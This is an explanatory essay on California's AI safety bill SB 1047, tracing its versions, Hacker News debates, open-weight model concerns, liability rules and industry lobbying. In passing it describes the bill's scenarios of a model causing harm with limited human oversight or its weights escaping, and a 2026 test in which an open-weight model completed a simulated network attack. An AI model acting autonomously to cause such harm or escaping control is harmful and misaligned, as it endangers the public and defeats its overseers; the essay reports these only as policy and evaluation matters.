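# The Hacker News debate over California's AI safety bill SB 1047

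## The bill, the website and the threads of 2024

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced on 7 February 2024. It would have placed safety duties on companies that train the largest and most expensive AI models, to prevent mass casualties and damage in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The Legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Three advocacy groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, sponsored the bill, according to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an official analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a June hearing. Industry associations such as the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed it.

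Users of Hacker News, a discussion site owned by the startup investor Y Combinator, argued about the bill in at least eleven threads from the week after its introduction until its veto. The bill went through twelve versions in that time, and some of the disagreements were between people who had different versions in mind.

### What the final text required

Whether the bill applied to a company depended on the term "covered model". Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the form sent to the governor, a model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOPs) and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices when training began. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further to change its behaviour, was also covered if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million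 of computing. From 2027 a state agency could reset the operation counts but not the dollar figures, which would rise only with inflation.

The duties also applied to "covered model derivatives": exact copies, copies combined with other software, and some fine-tuned copies below the 3 × 10^25 threshold. Oddly, the last item, read literally, covers a lightly fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so the definition excludes a hobbyist's cheap fine-tune unless another item covers it.

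"Critical harm", the thing developers had to guard against, covered four situations:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
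- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Before training the model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out a testing procedure, explain how the tests accounted for later changes to the model, and state the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The developer would publish a redacted copy and show the Attorney General the full one on request. "Full shutdown" meant stopping the training run and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies on other people's machines.

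Before releasing a model, a developer had to assess whether it could reasonably cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records good enough for a third party to repeat the tests. The developer also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Reasonable care is an old standard in negligence law, meaning the care a sensible person or company would take to avoid foreseeable harm. The bill gave courts four factors to weigh in applying the standard, none of them conclusive, including how the company's protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models.

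Other duties would last as long as the model was in use. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year, and a senior officer would sign an annual statement to the Attorney General. The company would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft or escape of the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model), if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. The company could not stop employees from taking safety concerns to the state or punish them for doing so. This protection would also cover contractors and unpaid advisers, as well as warnings about models too small for the bill's other rules to cover.

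The bill also required computing providers with clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second to identify any customer who used enough computing to train a covered model, ask about the purpose, keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's job. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would take 10^6 seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to reach the covered-model threshold of 10^26 operations.

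The Attorney General would enforce the bill through civil suits. If a developer's violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum would be about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. The Attorney General could also seek damages and court orders.

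### Twelve versions

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists the introduced bill, ten amended versions and the enrolled text of 3 September. The changes that matter for the Hacker News debate occur at five points.

| Version (2024) | Which models | What the developer had to establish | Oversight and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February, as introduced | More than 10^26 operations, or similar capability; no cost condition | A "positive safety determination" before training, or else a set of safety duties | A new Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology receives certifications and incident reports |
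| Spring: 20 March to 16 May | More than 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance; no cost condition | That it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | Frontier Model Division; certifications under penalty of perjury |
| 5 June | More than 10^26 operations **and** more than $100 million | "Reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability | Division and perjury both remain |
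| 20 June | As on 5 June, plus fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations or more | Reasonable assurance; no exemption from the duties | A five-member Board of Frontier Models above the Division; audits from 2028 |
| 19 and 22 August | Fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million | "Reasonable care" | Division and perjury gone; a nine-member board; audits from 2026 |

The 7 February text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* would have required developers to assess a model's safety before training it. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), a developer that could not make a positive determination would have had to have a shutdown capability and submit a yearly certificate of compliance to the Frontier Model Division. By June, the bill used the term "limited duty exemption" for a positive determination.

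For its first four months, the bill could cover a model that cost less than $100 million. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the 20 March text, lists computing power and similar performance as alternative tests. The performance test covered models expected to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Because training methods improve, a later developer might match that performance with far less computing power and money and still be covered. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on 5 June, replaced the performance test with the $100 million condition.

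The legal standard loosened in two steps. The original standard was to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a dangerous ability, which is close to proving a negative. The 5 June text replaced this with "reasonable assurance" and added that the phrase did not mean full or practical certainty. In August the standard changed from what the model could do to whether the developer had taken reasonable care, so a company that had behaved sensibly could meet it even if its model later proved dangerous.

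The August changes came partly from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It had asked Wiener to abolish the Frontier Model Division and remove criminal penalties and terms such as "perjury", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with significant amendments on 15 August. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed the bill from the start, complained in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that the Division "still exists in all but name" because the board had taken over its most important functions. He was about half right. The final text kept the power to issue safety guidance, which a state agency would write and the board would approve. But it removed the Division's authority to charge developers fees, and developers would now send their yearly statements to the Attorney General.

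Support in the Legislature fell while the bill was being narrowed. The Senate passed the 16 May version by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, according to the history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. Fortune (2024) gave the Assembly vote as 41 to 9, an early tally that differs from the final record.

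### How Hacker News works

Anyone with an account can submit a link or a question to Hacker News, and other users can vote it up. The software divides a story's points by a power of the time since submission, so the story needs a steady supply of votes to stay near the top. Hacker News gives this formula in its FAQ and says it ranks the comments in a thread the same way. No one can downvote stories, but users can downvote comments once they have enough "karma", roughly the upvotes on their posts minus the downvotes.

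The same page lists other influences on rank besides votes: user flags, anti-abuse software, software that demotes overheated discussions, and moderators' decisions. A flag is a user's report that a post does not belong on the site. According to Y Combinator's *An Update on Hacker News*, flagging requires 30 karma, which nearly every regular user has, and moderators review flags. In 2017 a moderator told the programmer Drew DeVault that the staff often pushed posts down the ranking for breaking the site's guidelines but seldom deleted or hid them. DeVault (2017) published the exchange in *Analyzing HN moderation & censorship*.

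Under Hacker News's guidelines, most stories about politics are off-topic unless they are "evidence of some interesting new phenomenon". A story about SB 1047, a state bill about AI, is a borderline case, so a user could flag it in good faith.

The number of comments on a thread is therefore a poor measure of how much people cared. A thread with eight comments may have bored readers, been flagged, or been demoted by the penalty for heated arguments. This matters somewhat more here because Y Combinator, which owns the site, was a party to the dispute. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reported a letter against the bill from Y Combinator and more than 130 startup founders. The thread about Y Combinator's opposition is among those with very few comments.

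### The eleven threads

When news of the veto reached Hacker News, a user commented with a list of ten earlier threads, giving the title, month and number of comments for each. The right-hand column of the table below adds the version of the bill in print at the time.

| Month (2024) | Thread | Comments | Version in print |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | On the Proposed California SB 1047 | 115 | 7 February |
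| April | Call-to-Action on SB 1047 | 103 | 16 April |
| April | SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety | 190 | 16 April |
| April | California Senate bill to crush OpenAI competitors fast tracked for a vote | 16 | 16 April |
| May | Misconceptions about SB 1047 | 35 | 30 April |
| May | California residents: call your legislators about AI bill SB 1047 | 11 | 30 April or 16 May |
| May | California Senate Passes SB 1047 | 42 | 16 May |
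| June | California AI bill becomes a lightning rod | 2 | 5 or 20 June |
| June | Y Combinator, AI startups oppose California AI safety bill | 8 | 5 or 20 June |
| September | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google employees support California AI bill | 26 | Final text |

Some of these pairings rest on inference. The largest thread has the same title as an open letter by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (Howard, 2024). The letter is dated 29 April, so this April thread opened on the 29th or 30th. Hacker News numbers its posts in sequence, and the other two April threads have numbers close enough to date them to about the same days. The numbers also date "Misconceptions" to early May.

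The ten threads have 548 comments. The three from April account for 309 of them, or 56 percent, and the February thread for another 21 percent. The February thread has the same title as a long section-by-section reading of the bill by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *On the Proposed California SB 1047*. His later *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* traces that spring's wave of objections to a claim, which he calls disputed and seemingly incorrect, that the Legislature had "fast tracked" the bill. The official history supports him. A Senate committee approved the bill on 23 April, and the next committee set a hearing for 6 May, then held the bill over for ten days. The full Senate voted on 21 May.

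Of the 548 comments in the ten threads, 512 (93 percent) are in threads that opened before 5 June. Nearly all of the comments therefore responded to a bill that had no $100 million condition, included a Frontier Model Division, and had company officers certify under penalty of perjury (see the table of versions). The June threads add ten comments. Only the September thread and the thread on the veto opened after "reasonable care" was added to the bill.

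Some commenters also relied on old versions of the bill. In the veto thread, one recommended Howard's letter as the best case against the bill, and another quoted Howard's complaint that the definition of a covered model was "extremely broad". Someone replied by asking which open models costing more than $100 million Howard could have had in mind. That was a fair question about the bill Newsom vetoed, but Howard wrote the letter five weeks before the bill had a cost condition. Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter objected that the bill's definition of an "artificial intelligence model" would cover almost any computer program, but quoted wording that the Legislature had replaced by 5 June.

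The list of ten may well be incomplete. The user who posted it headed it "Related. Others?", inviting additions, and it includes nothing from July or August, when Anthropic made its proposals, the bill was last amended and the Assembly voted. A gap in one user's list is weak evidence that Hacker News ignored those events. The titles also don't show what commenters thought, because a title usually comes from the submitted page. The 190 comments under Howard's may have been for him or against him in any proportion.

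The veto thread is the best evidence of what users argued and how others answered them, because its comments survive in a public copy. The copy leaves out usernames and scores and prints many comments twice. Twenty hostile remarks in it could come from twenty people or from five, so it cannot be used to count how many users were on each side. It also doesn't show which comments other readers voted up or down, so one supporter's complaint there of being downvoted cannot be checked.

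## Would the bill have stopped developers releasing open models?

The largest Hacker News thread on SB 1047 was about Jeremy Howard's letter of April 2024. His main concern was open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights so that anyone can run or modify them. Hacker News users mostly call these models open source. The bill's final text did not ban publishing weights, but it did forbid releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That rule would have been harder to meet for open models than for closed ones, because users can remove an open model's safeguards.

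### Howard's argument

In the letter, Howard compared an AI model to a word processor, a calculator or a web browser, because the makers of such tools cannot ensure that no one ever uses them to do harm. If the law held makers liable anyway, he argued, only big companies with well-funded legal teams could afford to build these tools. He also expected the bill to make AI less safe, since open development lets more experts look for faults. The AI researcher Andrew Ng made a similar argument in *Blenders versus bombs*, calling it "practically impossible" for a builder to ensure that nobody would use a model to cause, say, $500 million in damage.

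Howard (2024) gave the technical reasons in June. *What policy makers need to know about AI* distinguishes releasing a model, which means handing over its weights and code, from deploying it, which means running it inside a working system such as ChatGPT. A company can put filters and human checks around a model it deploys, but it has no such control over weights it releases, because anyone who downloads them can leave out the filters and fine-tune the model to behave differently.

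Howard's example was Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese model. When a researcher asked it about the detention camps in Xinjiang, its answer called them a lie. Other developers then fine-tuned it into a model called Dolphin in about 0.03 percent of the original training time. Dolphin's answer to the same question described the detention of an estimated one million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims. Howard argued that if a few hours of work can change a model that much, no one can show that a model is safe before releasing it, so a law requiring this would prevent anyone from releasing one.

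This argument depends on how much the bill required. Howard described it as requiring developers to check that a model could not cause harm. That was close to the spring text, which required them to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a dangerous ability, but it poorly describes the August text, which required reasonable care and prohibited only unreasonable risks. A browser maker can't guarantee that its browser is harmless either, but can still take reasonable care.

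Howard also thought the bill might fail to cover large models at all. It defined AI as a system that infers "how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments". A base model, the product of the first and longest stage of training, only predicts missing words, so Howard doubted it fitted the definition. More than 99 percent of the computing usually goes into the base model, so the later stages would use too little to reach the threshold on their own.

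Two days later, Howard (2024), in *The definition of 'Artificial Intelligence' in SB 1047*, traced the wording to AB 2885, a bill meant to standardise the definition of AI across California law. Its drafters had combined older definitions, all of which described systems. Howard proposed regulating "covered systems" instead of covered models. He acknowledged that the duties would then fall on people who use a model, which would prevent some accidents by well-meaning users but would not stop a bad actor.

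A court probably would have rejected the base-model loophole. The final text kept the wording about environments but used it to define "artificial intelligence", leaving "artificial intelligence model" undefined. It also defined a developer as whoever performs the "initial training" of a covered model, and gave fine-tuning a separate threshold. Those provisions make little sense unless the bill covered base models. A word predictor's output can also influence a computer once someone connects the two.

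### The incident, shutdown and release clauses

In the thread about the veto, one user summed up SB 1047 as a ban on publishing the weights of models "past a certain size". Another replied that this was "nowhere in the bill" and blamed its opponents for the confusion. A third answered with the definition of an "artificial intelligence safety incident". Three of the four kinds of incident, this user wrote, "require that the weights be kept secret":

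- theft, malicious use, inadvertent release or escape of the weights;
- a critical failure of controls, including controls on modifying the model;
- unauthorized use of the model to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

The user had a point, since the definition suits a company that keeps its weights on its own servers. But under the California Legislature's final text, an incident directly triggered only a duty to report it. It was not in itself a violation, and it did not oblige anyone to withdraw a model. Deliberately publishing a model also doesn't count as theft or "inadvertent release".

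A developer may not have had to report the abuse of a downloaded copy. The bill would have required developers to report incidents affecting "the covered model" or derivatives they controlled. An exact copy on someone else's machine is a derivative that the developer does not control.

The user could have made a stronger case with a different clause, which would have required developers to put in place reasonable protections against "unsafe post-training modifications" before training began. Publishing a model's weights gives up most of that protection. But the protections only had to be appropriate to the model's risks, so a model with no dangerous abilities would have needed few.

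The shutdown duty was less of an obstacle than many opponents thought, because it did not extend to copies on other people's machines. Howard's letter listed "mandatory shutdowns" among the burdens on open developers, who can't switch off a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. The limit on the duty was not a late concession, since a version from before June already had a similar one. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, a supporter's reading of the August text, treats the limit as a special exemption for open models, and possibly a dangerous one, because nobody could shut down an open model everywhere if an emergency required it.

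The serious obstacle to open release was the bill's rule against making a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model *or a derivative of it* would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Testing only the version that refuses dangerous requests would not have been enough, because an open developer would also have had to consider what the model could do after someone trained the refusals away.

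A developer could have published a model that had no dangerous ability for fine-tuning to uncover. If the model had such an ability and only its refusals kept people from using it, the developer would have had to remove the ability, find safeguards that survive fine-tuning, or keep the weights private. A developer that kept the weights private could also have filtered requests and banned users.

Informed people on both sides more or less agreed that the bill could discourage the release of open frontier models, but disagreed about whether that was bad. Mowshowitz wrote that the bill would hold back open models more than closed ones only to the extent that they were more dangerous. Dean Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional, thought the bill would make open models at the future frontier "challenging, if not impossible". He also pointed out that protecting a model against harmful fine-tuning might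 make it perform worse, and that the bill had no rule for that trade-off. *SB 1047*, in the newsletter Accountable AI, dismissed the worry about small firms because of the bill's dollar thresholds, but took seriously the worry that it would discourage open frontier models. Mozilla (2024), the maker of Firefox, was still warning of "serious harms" to open source after the bill had passed.

The claim that the bill would have banned open models outright had less support. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* put it among the "dumb objections", which is fair if the claim is taken literally. It is plausible, though, that the bill would have stopped companies from openly releasing some future models.

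### Who could sue, and for what

Only the Attorney General could have sued a developer for violating the safety duties. To win a penalty, the state would have had to prove two things:

1. The developer broke one of the bill's duties, for example by skipping its own tests or by releasing a model despite an unreasonable risk.
2. That violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety.

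A company that met its duties could therefore release a model and owe no penalty, even if someone later used it in a terrible attack. The state could seek damages, including punitive damages. The bill gave victims no new right to sue, but they kept their existing right to sue for negligence.

SB 1047 would have voided any contract term that waived liability for violating it, or that shifted this liability to users in exchange for access. People who give software away normally rely on a licence that disclaims liability, and Ball called such waivers a key part of open source's success. A commenter in the veto thread asked whether the maintainers of Python packages would be next. The clause would not have affected them, since they don't train covered models, but a company publishing a covered model could not have relied on the usual disclaimer against the state.

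The bill's exclusion for publicly accessible information also protected developers. A Hacker News user cited an earlier wording of it when correcting a press report that quoted someone called Pliny as saying "all" AI models would meet the bill's test for a hazardous model. The user pointed out that the bill's term was now "critical harm", not "hazardous capabilities", and that the test required mass casualties or $500 million in damage, caused in specified ways. Given the exclusion, the user thought it very likely that no publicly available model qualified.

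That was a sound correction for the models of 2024, and it also answers part of Ball's case. Ball wrote that people could trick nearly all models into giving "precise instructions" for an attack on critical infrastructure, but instructions alone were not a critical harm under the bill. The attack had to happen and cause damage on the required scale, and instructions copied from public sources did not count. However, that exclusion covered only information. If a model carried out the attack itself, it would not matter that the attacker could have read about the method online.

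Other users objected to the legal standard. One wrote in the veto thread that "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk" sounded like terms people could litigate endlessly. Another expected lawyers to bring emotional stories before sympathetic juries. Someone replied that the bill was about nuclear weapons and massive hacks, not such stories. The reply is right about critical harm, but a family could already sue over a single death under ordinary negligence law.

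Mowshowitz defended reasonable care as the default standard in American common law and argued that the alternatives are worse. Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm however careful it was. A government checklist would be rigid and easy to game. He also argued that the bill could hardly threaten anyone's business by forbidding negligence, which was already unlawful. The bill added published safety plans, audits and a state official with clear standing to sue, all of which make negligence easier to prove.

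The two positions are compatible: the standard was ordinary, but its application to AI models would have been new.

Courts judge care partly by what others in the same trade do, and the bill included that comparison among its factors. Few companies train models that large, and several of the biggest keep their weights private, so the comparison could have counted against an open developer. Ball had wanted the safety plan to largely settle whether a developer was liable, which was how he understood Anthropic's proposal. The final text made the plan only one factor among several, so he feared "in essence, strict liability", especially for open models. That goes too far, since a developer could still have won by showing that it had tested carefully and acted on the results. But the first few defendants would have had little precedent to guide them.

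### A worked example

Suppose a company spends $150 million on computing to train a model, using more than 10^26 operations, and publishes the weights. A startup fine-tunes the model for $2 million. Criminals then use the startup's version in a cyberattack that causes $600 million of damage.

The original model is a covered model, so its developer has all the duties in the bill. The startup has none of them, because it spent less than $10 million. The startup could still be sued for ordinary negligence, and the criminals are liable for their crimes.

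It is less clear than either side assumed whether the original developer would have been responsible for the startup's version. Mowshowitz read the bill as leaving the original developer responsible for any fine-tune costing less than $10 million, which was probably the intention. But the item on fine-tuned copies, read literally, leaves out anything that cheap. At $1 million per 10^24 operations, it would cover only fine-tunes costing between $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General would still have had two other arguments. A copy "combined with other software" was also a derivative, and attackers would probably have connected the model to other tools. The state could also have argued that the original model itself materially enabled the attack.

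The $600 million exceeds the $500 million threshold, but the amount alone does not make the attack a critical harm. The attack would also have to be on critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. The model would have to either carry it out or give precise instructions that weren't reasonably available elsewhere. Otherwise, the state would have to show that the case fell under the clause on autonomous conduct or the one on harms of comparable severity.

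The state would then have had to prove that the developer broke a duty and that the breach caused the damage. If the developer had tested fine-tuned copies before release, found no serious hacking ability and followed its protocol, it would have had a good defence. Its defence would have been weak if it had found the ability and released the model anyway, or had never tested for it.

The maximum fine would be 10 percent of $150 million, or $15 million, for a first violation and 30 percent, or $45 million, for a later one. The $15 million is only 2.5 percent of the damage, so the larger threat to the company would be a claim for compensation, which could reach hundreds of millions of dollars.

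If the startup had used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning, it would have become the developer of a new covered model, with its own duties. Most fine-tuning is far smaller than that. In Howard's Dolphin example, fine-tuning cost 0.03 percent as much as training the original model, and at that rate fine-tuning this model would cost about $45,000.

### Open-weight models in late 2026

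Open-weight models can now do some of what the bill's supporters feared. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, on a simulated corporate network. The model completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The network was deliberately vulnerable and the evaluators gave the model initial access, so the test falls far short of showing $500 million of real damage. But the exclusion that reassured the Hacker News user in 2024 would not have covered this, because the model was carrying out an attack rather than repeating public information.

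Moonshot later published K3's weights. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the UK institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, and warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before releasing the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. K3 had scored 33 percent. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called the company's account of these cuts unusually frank for a model launch.

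This counts against Howard's claim from June 2024 that a developer can install safeguards in a system but has no equivalent for a model. Moonshot weakened the model's hacking ability itself, which is more useful in an open model than teaching it to refuse. A developer facing a suit under SB 1047 could have cited such a step as evidence of reasonable care. It might not have been enough, because the weakened model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Someone with the weights and suitable data could also try to train the lost skill back in, and the drop in the test score doesn't measure how hard that would be.

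Moonshot's decision also doesn't settle whether SB 1047 would have driven open developers away, because California had no such law when the company made it. Howard had predicted that restricting open models there would leave Americans relying on Chinese ones. The bill failed, and Moonshot, a Chinese company, still published a strong open model, K3. It scored close to leading Western models on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

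## Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz and the charge of regulatory capture

Y Combinator, which owns Hacker News, publicly opposed SB 1047 on 21 June 2024 in a letter signed by more than 140 founders of AI startups. Luther Lowe, its head of public policy, said the letter "bubbled up" from the founders in less than 48 hours and represented "Little Tech", according to *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento*, an issue of Politico's California newsletter (Gardiner and Korte, 2024). Y Combinator sent the letter to Ash Kalra and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's judiciary and privacy committees. About half of the young companies Y Combinator supported worked on AI, so it had money at stake. The newest version of the bill was one day old when the letter came out, and probably few signers had studied it.

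The founders wanted the people who misuse a model to be held responsible, rather than its developer. They called the computing threshold arbitrary and the shutdown duty a possible "de facto ban" on open-source AI. They also expected companies to leave California, and thought the wording was loose enough that a court could apply it to Google's search algorithm. This last concern was the weakest, because the bill's cost and computing thresholds already excluded ordinary software.

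### Could developers have gone to jail?

The founders' most widely circulated sentence was about perjury. They wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*. Senator Wiener (2024) replied on 1 July, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so a good-faith mistake or a wrong prediction about a model does not qualify.

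Wiener was right about this. At the time, the bill required a company's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. According to LegiScan's copy of the 3 July version, the officer had to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause, assess the risk that the safety protocol would fail to prevent them, and explain how they had checked that the company complied. An officer who certified tests they knew nobody had run could have committed perjury, but one who honestly judged the risk to be low would not have, even if an attack later proved them wrong.

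Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reaches the same conclusion and adds that prosecutors rarely charge perjury, because intent is hard to prove. But Wiener went too far when he told Politico that this was "not a bill that's going to send anyone to prison", since an executive who lied could have been jailed for perjury. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the industry group Chamber of Progress, notes that perjury carries up to four years in California. The Senate Appropriations Committee had estimated that counties might spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on jailing more people for perjury, according to *Block SB 1047* in From the New World, an opponent's newsletter.

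*California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* made a more careful version of the complaint, asking how a team could swear that its protections were "appropriate" when leading researchers disagreed about which protections would be appropriate. The law would not have punished an honest answer, but an executive with doubts might still have hesitated to sign. The Legislature removed the perjury penalty in August, which made the question moot.

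Wiener made a mistake of his own in the same letter. He told the investors that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The July version of the bill required actual harm or an imminent threat before a court could order a model shut down or deleted, but it let the state seek a fine for any violation from 2026 on. A company that skipped its safety tests could therefore have been fined even if nothing went wrong. Brookings confirms that the limit Wiener described was added only in the August amendments. He was more accurate in reminding the investors that ordinary tort law already applied to models of every size.

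In late July, Y Combinator invited Wiener to its San Francisco headquarters to discuss AI regulation, along with Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and Jonathan Kanter of the Justice Department's antitrust division. Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, sat in the front row but did not debate Wiener, according to GovTech's *Will California's Proposed AI Models Act Stifle Innovation?*, reprinted from the San Francisco Chronicle. Andrew Ng, a surprise speaker, said that if makers of electric motors had to ensure nobody used the motors illegally, "I would stop making electric motors." A founder asked whether companies would withhold models from California, as some had from the European Union. Wiener thought it unlikely because his bill was much narrower than the EU's law. Tan said afterwards that he still disagreed with Wiener.

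### The Andreessen Horowitz campaign

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) fought the bill with podcasts, letters and a website. It had investments in nearly 100 AI companies, including developers of open models. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, its partner Midha (2024) called the bill "blatant regulatory capture" and urged listeners to phone their Assembly members. He argued that large companies, unlike small ones, could afford lawyers to shape the bill's definitions, and that there should be "zero liability at the model layer". He also asked whether the $100 million threshold would include salaries and data. By early July, the bill's text specified that only computing counted.

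On 2 August, a16z's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, answered Wiener's letter point by point in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He disputed Wiener's assurance that the bill would not affect startups. He wrote that several startups in a16z's portfolio had raised well over $100 million to train models, and that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model "in any way".

The first point is partly fair, because a young startup can be large. But the $100 million threshold applied to the cost of computing for one model, not to a company's total funding. The second point is wrong, because a startup that fine-tuned a covered model using less than 3 × 10^25 operations had no duties under the bill. Ramaswamy was right that the fine-tuning rule had no dollar minimum yet; the Legislature added one later that month.

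He also pointed to at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, including Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, as a sign that the bill would soon cover many companies. But that threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and these were original models. According to Wiener, no publicly released model had yet reached 10^26 operations, so there was no covered model to fine-tune.

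Ramaswamy did better on three other points:

- **Perjury.** He conceded that it required willful conduct, but predicted that lawyers would tell executives to list every imaginable risk, which would make the certificates less informative. He cited research on financial disclosures where this had happened. It is a more plausible cost than jail for failing to foresee misuse.
- **Shutdown.** Wiener had called it "crystal clear" that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. The July text limited the duty to *derivatives* the developer controlled, but it also listed "a covered model" with no such limit. Brookings calls the wording ambiguous. The August amendments fixed it.
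- **Geography.** Wiener wrote that the bill applied to developers doing business in California, wherever they were based. Ramaswamy replied that it had no such condition, and the definition of a developer indeed doesn't mention California.

He concluded from the missing condition that companies could escape the bill by leaving California. Yet he also argued that the bill was unconstitutional because it burdened interstate commerce too heavily. A lawyer can plead both, but a law that applied only within California would not burden much commerce outside it. A court would probably have applied the bill to any company offering a covered model to Californians.

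Neither side had much evidence on whether businesses would leave. Ramaswamy listed companies that had moved their headquarters or built elsewhere, including Tesla and Apple, and noted that San Francisco and San Jose had lost tech jobs between 2022 and 2023. Wiener answered that people had made the same prediction about California's privacy law, and that "Miami and Austin are not a thing" for frontier technology.

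### Did the leading labs want the bill?

Midha's charge of regulatory capture also came up in the Hacker News thread on the veto. "Someone commoditized your product, so you make it illegal for them," one user wrote, and compared the bill to outlawing Linux for the benefit of Microsoft and Apple. Another said its backers "were trying to legislate against future competitors". Others asked why OpenAI and Google, which sell access to closed models, opposed the bill if it would have crushed open ones.

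The companies' positions in August 2024 were these:

| Company | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed; wanted the federal government to set rules for frontier models |
| Google | Opposed |
| Meta | Opposed; also backed the AI Alliance, which opposed the bill |
| Anthropic | Sought changes in July; after the amendments, thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs but was not certain |
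| xAI | Its owner, Elon Musk, said that California should probably pass the bill |

One Hacker News user called Anthropic "a major advocate" for the bill. Another corrected this to "cautious support", which is more accurate. A third seemed to recall that the big labs had once supported the bill. Some of their staff did, and 119 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter in favour of it, but they did not speak for their employers.

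Users who believed in the capture theory had several explanations for the opposition. One user cited the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which Facebook and Google opposed even though, in this user's view, it increased their market share. A law can increase a company's market share and still reduce its sales. For example, a company with 30 percent of a $100 billion market has $30 billion in sales. If a law raises its share to 35 percent but shrinks the market to $80 billion, its sales fall to $28 billion.

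Another explanation was that big companies are the natural targets of lawsuits and care most about legal certainty. The user who raised the GDPR added that Google and Microsoft might not have been able to estimate their likely fines, which could itself be a reason to oppose the bill. Another commenter thought a near-monopolist would have supported it, but that the leading labs were competing too hard with one another to gain much from the loss of open models.

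Any of these may be true, but they make the theory impossible to disprove, because a company's support is taken as proof of capture and its opposition only as proof that it feared a smaller market. To know whether the bill would have favoured established firms, one has to look at who would have had to pay to comply with it.

Companies below the thresholds would have paid nothing directly. Above them, fines rose with the cost of the model, but audits and legal advice cost roughly the same whatever its size. If audits and legal advice came to $3 million a year, that would be 3 percent of the computing cost of a $100 million model and 0.3 percent for a $1 billion one. So Midha had a point about regressive costs, but they would have fallen on well-funded challengers to the largest labs, not on the typical Y Combinator startup.

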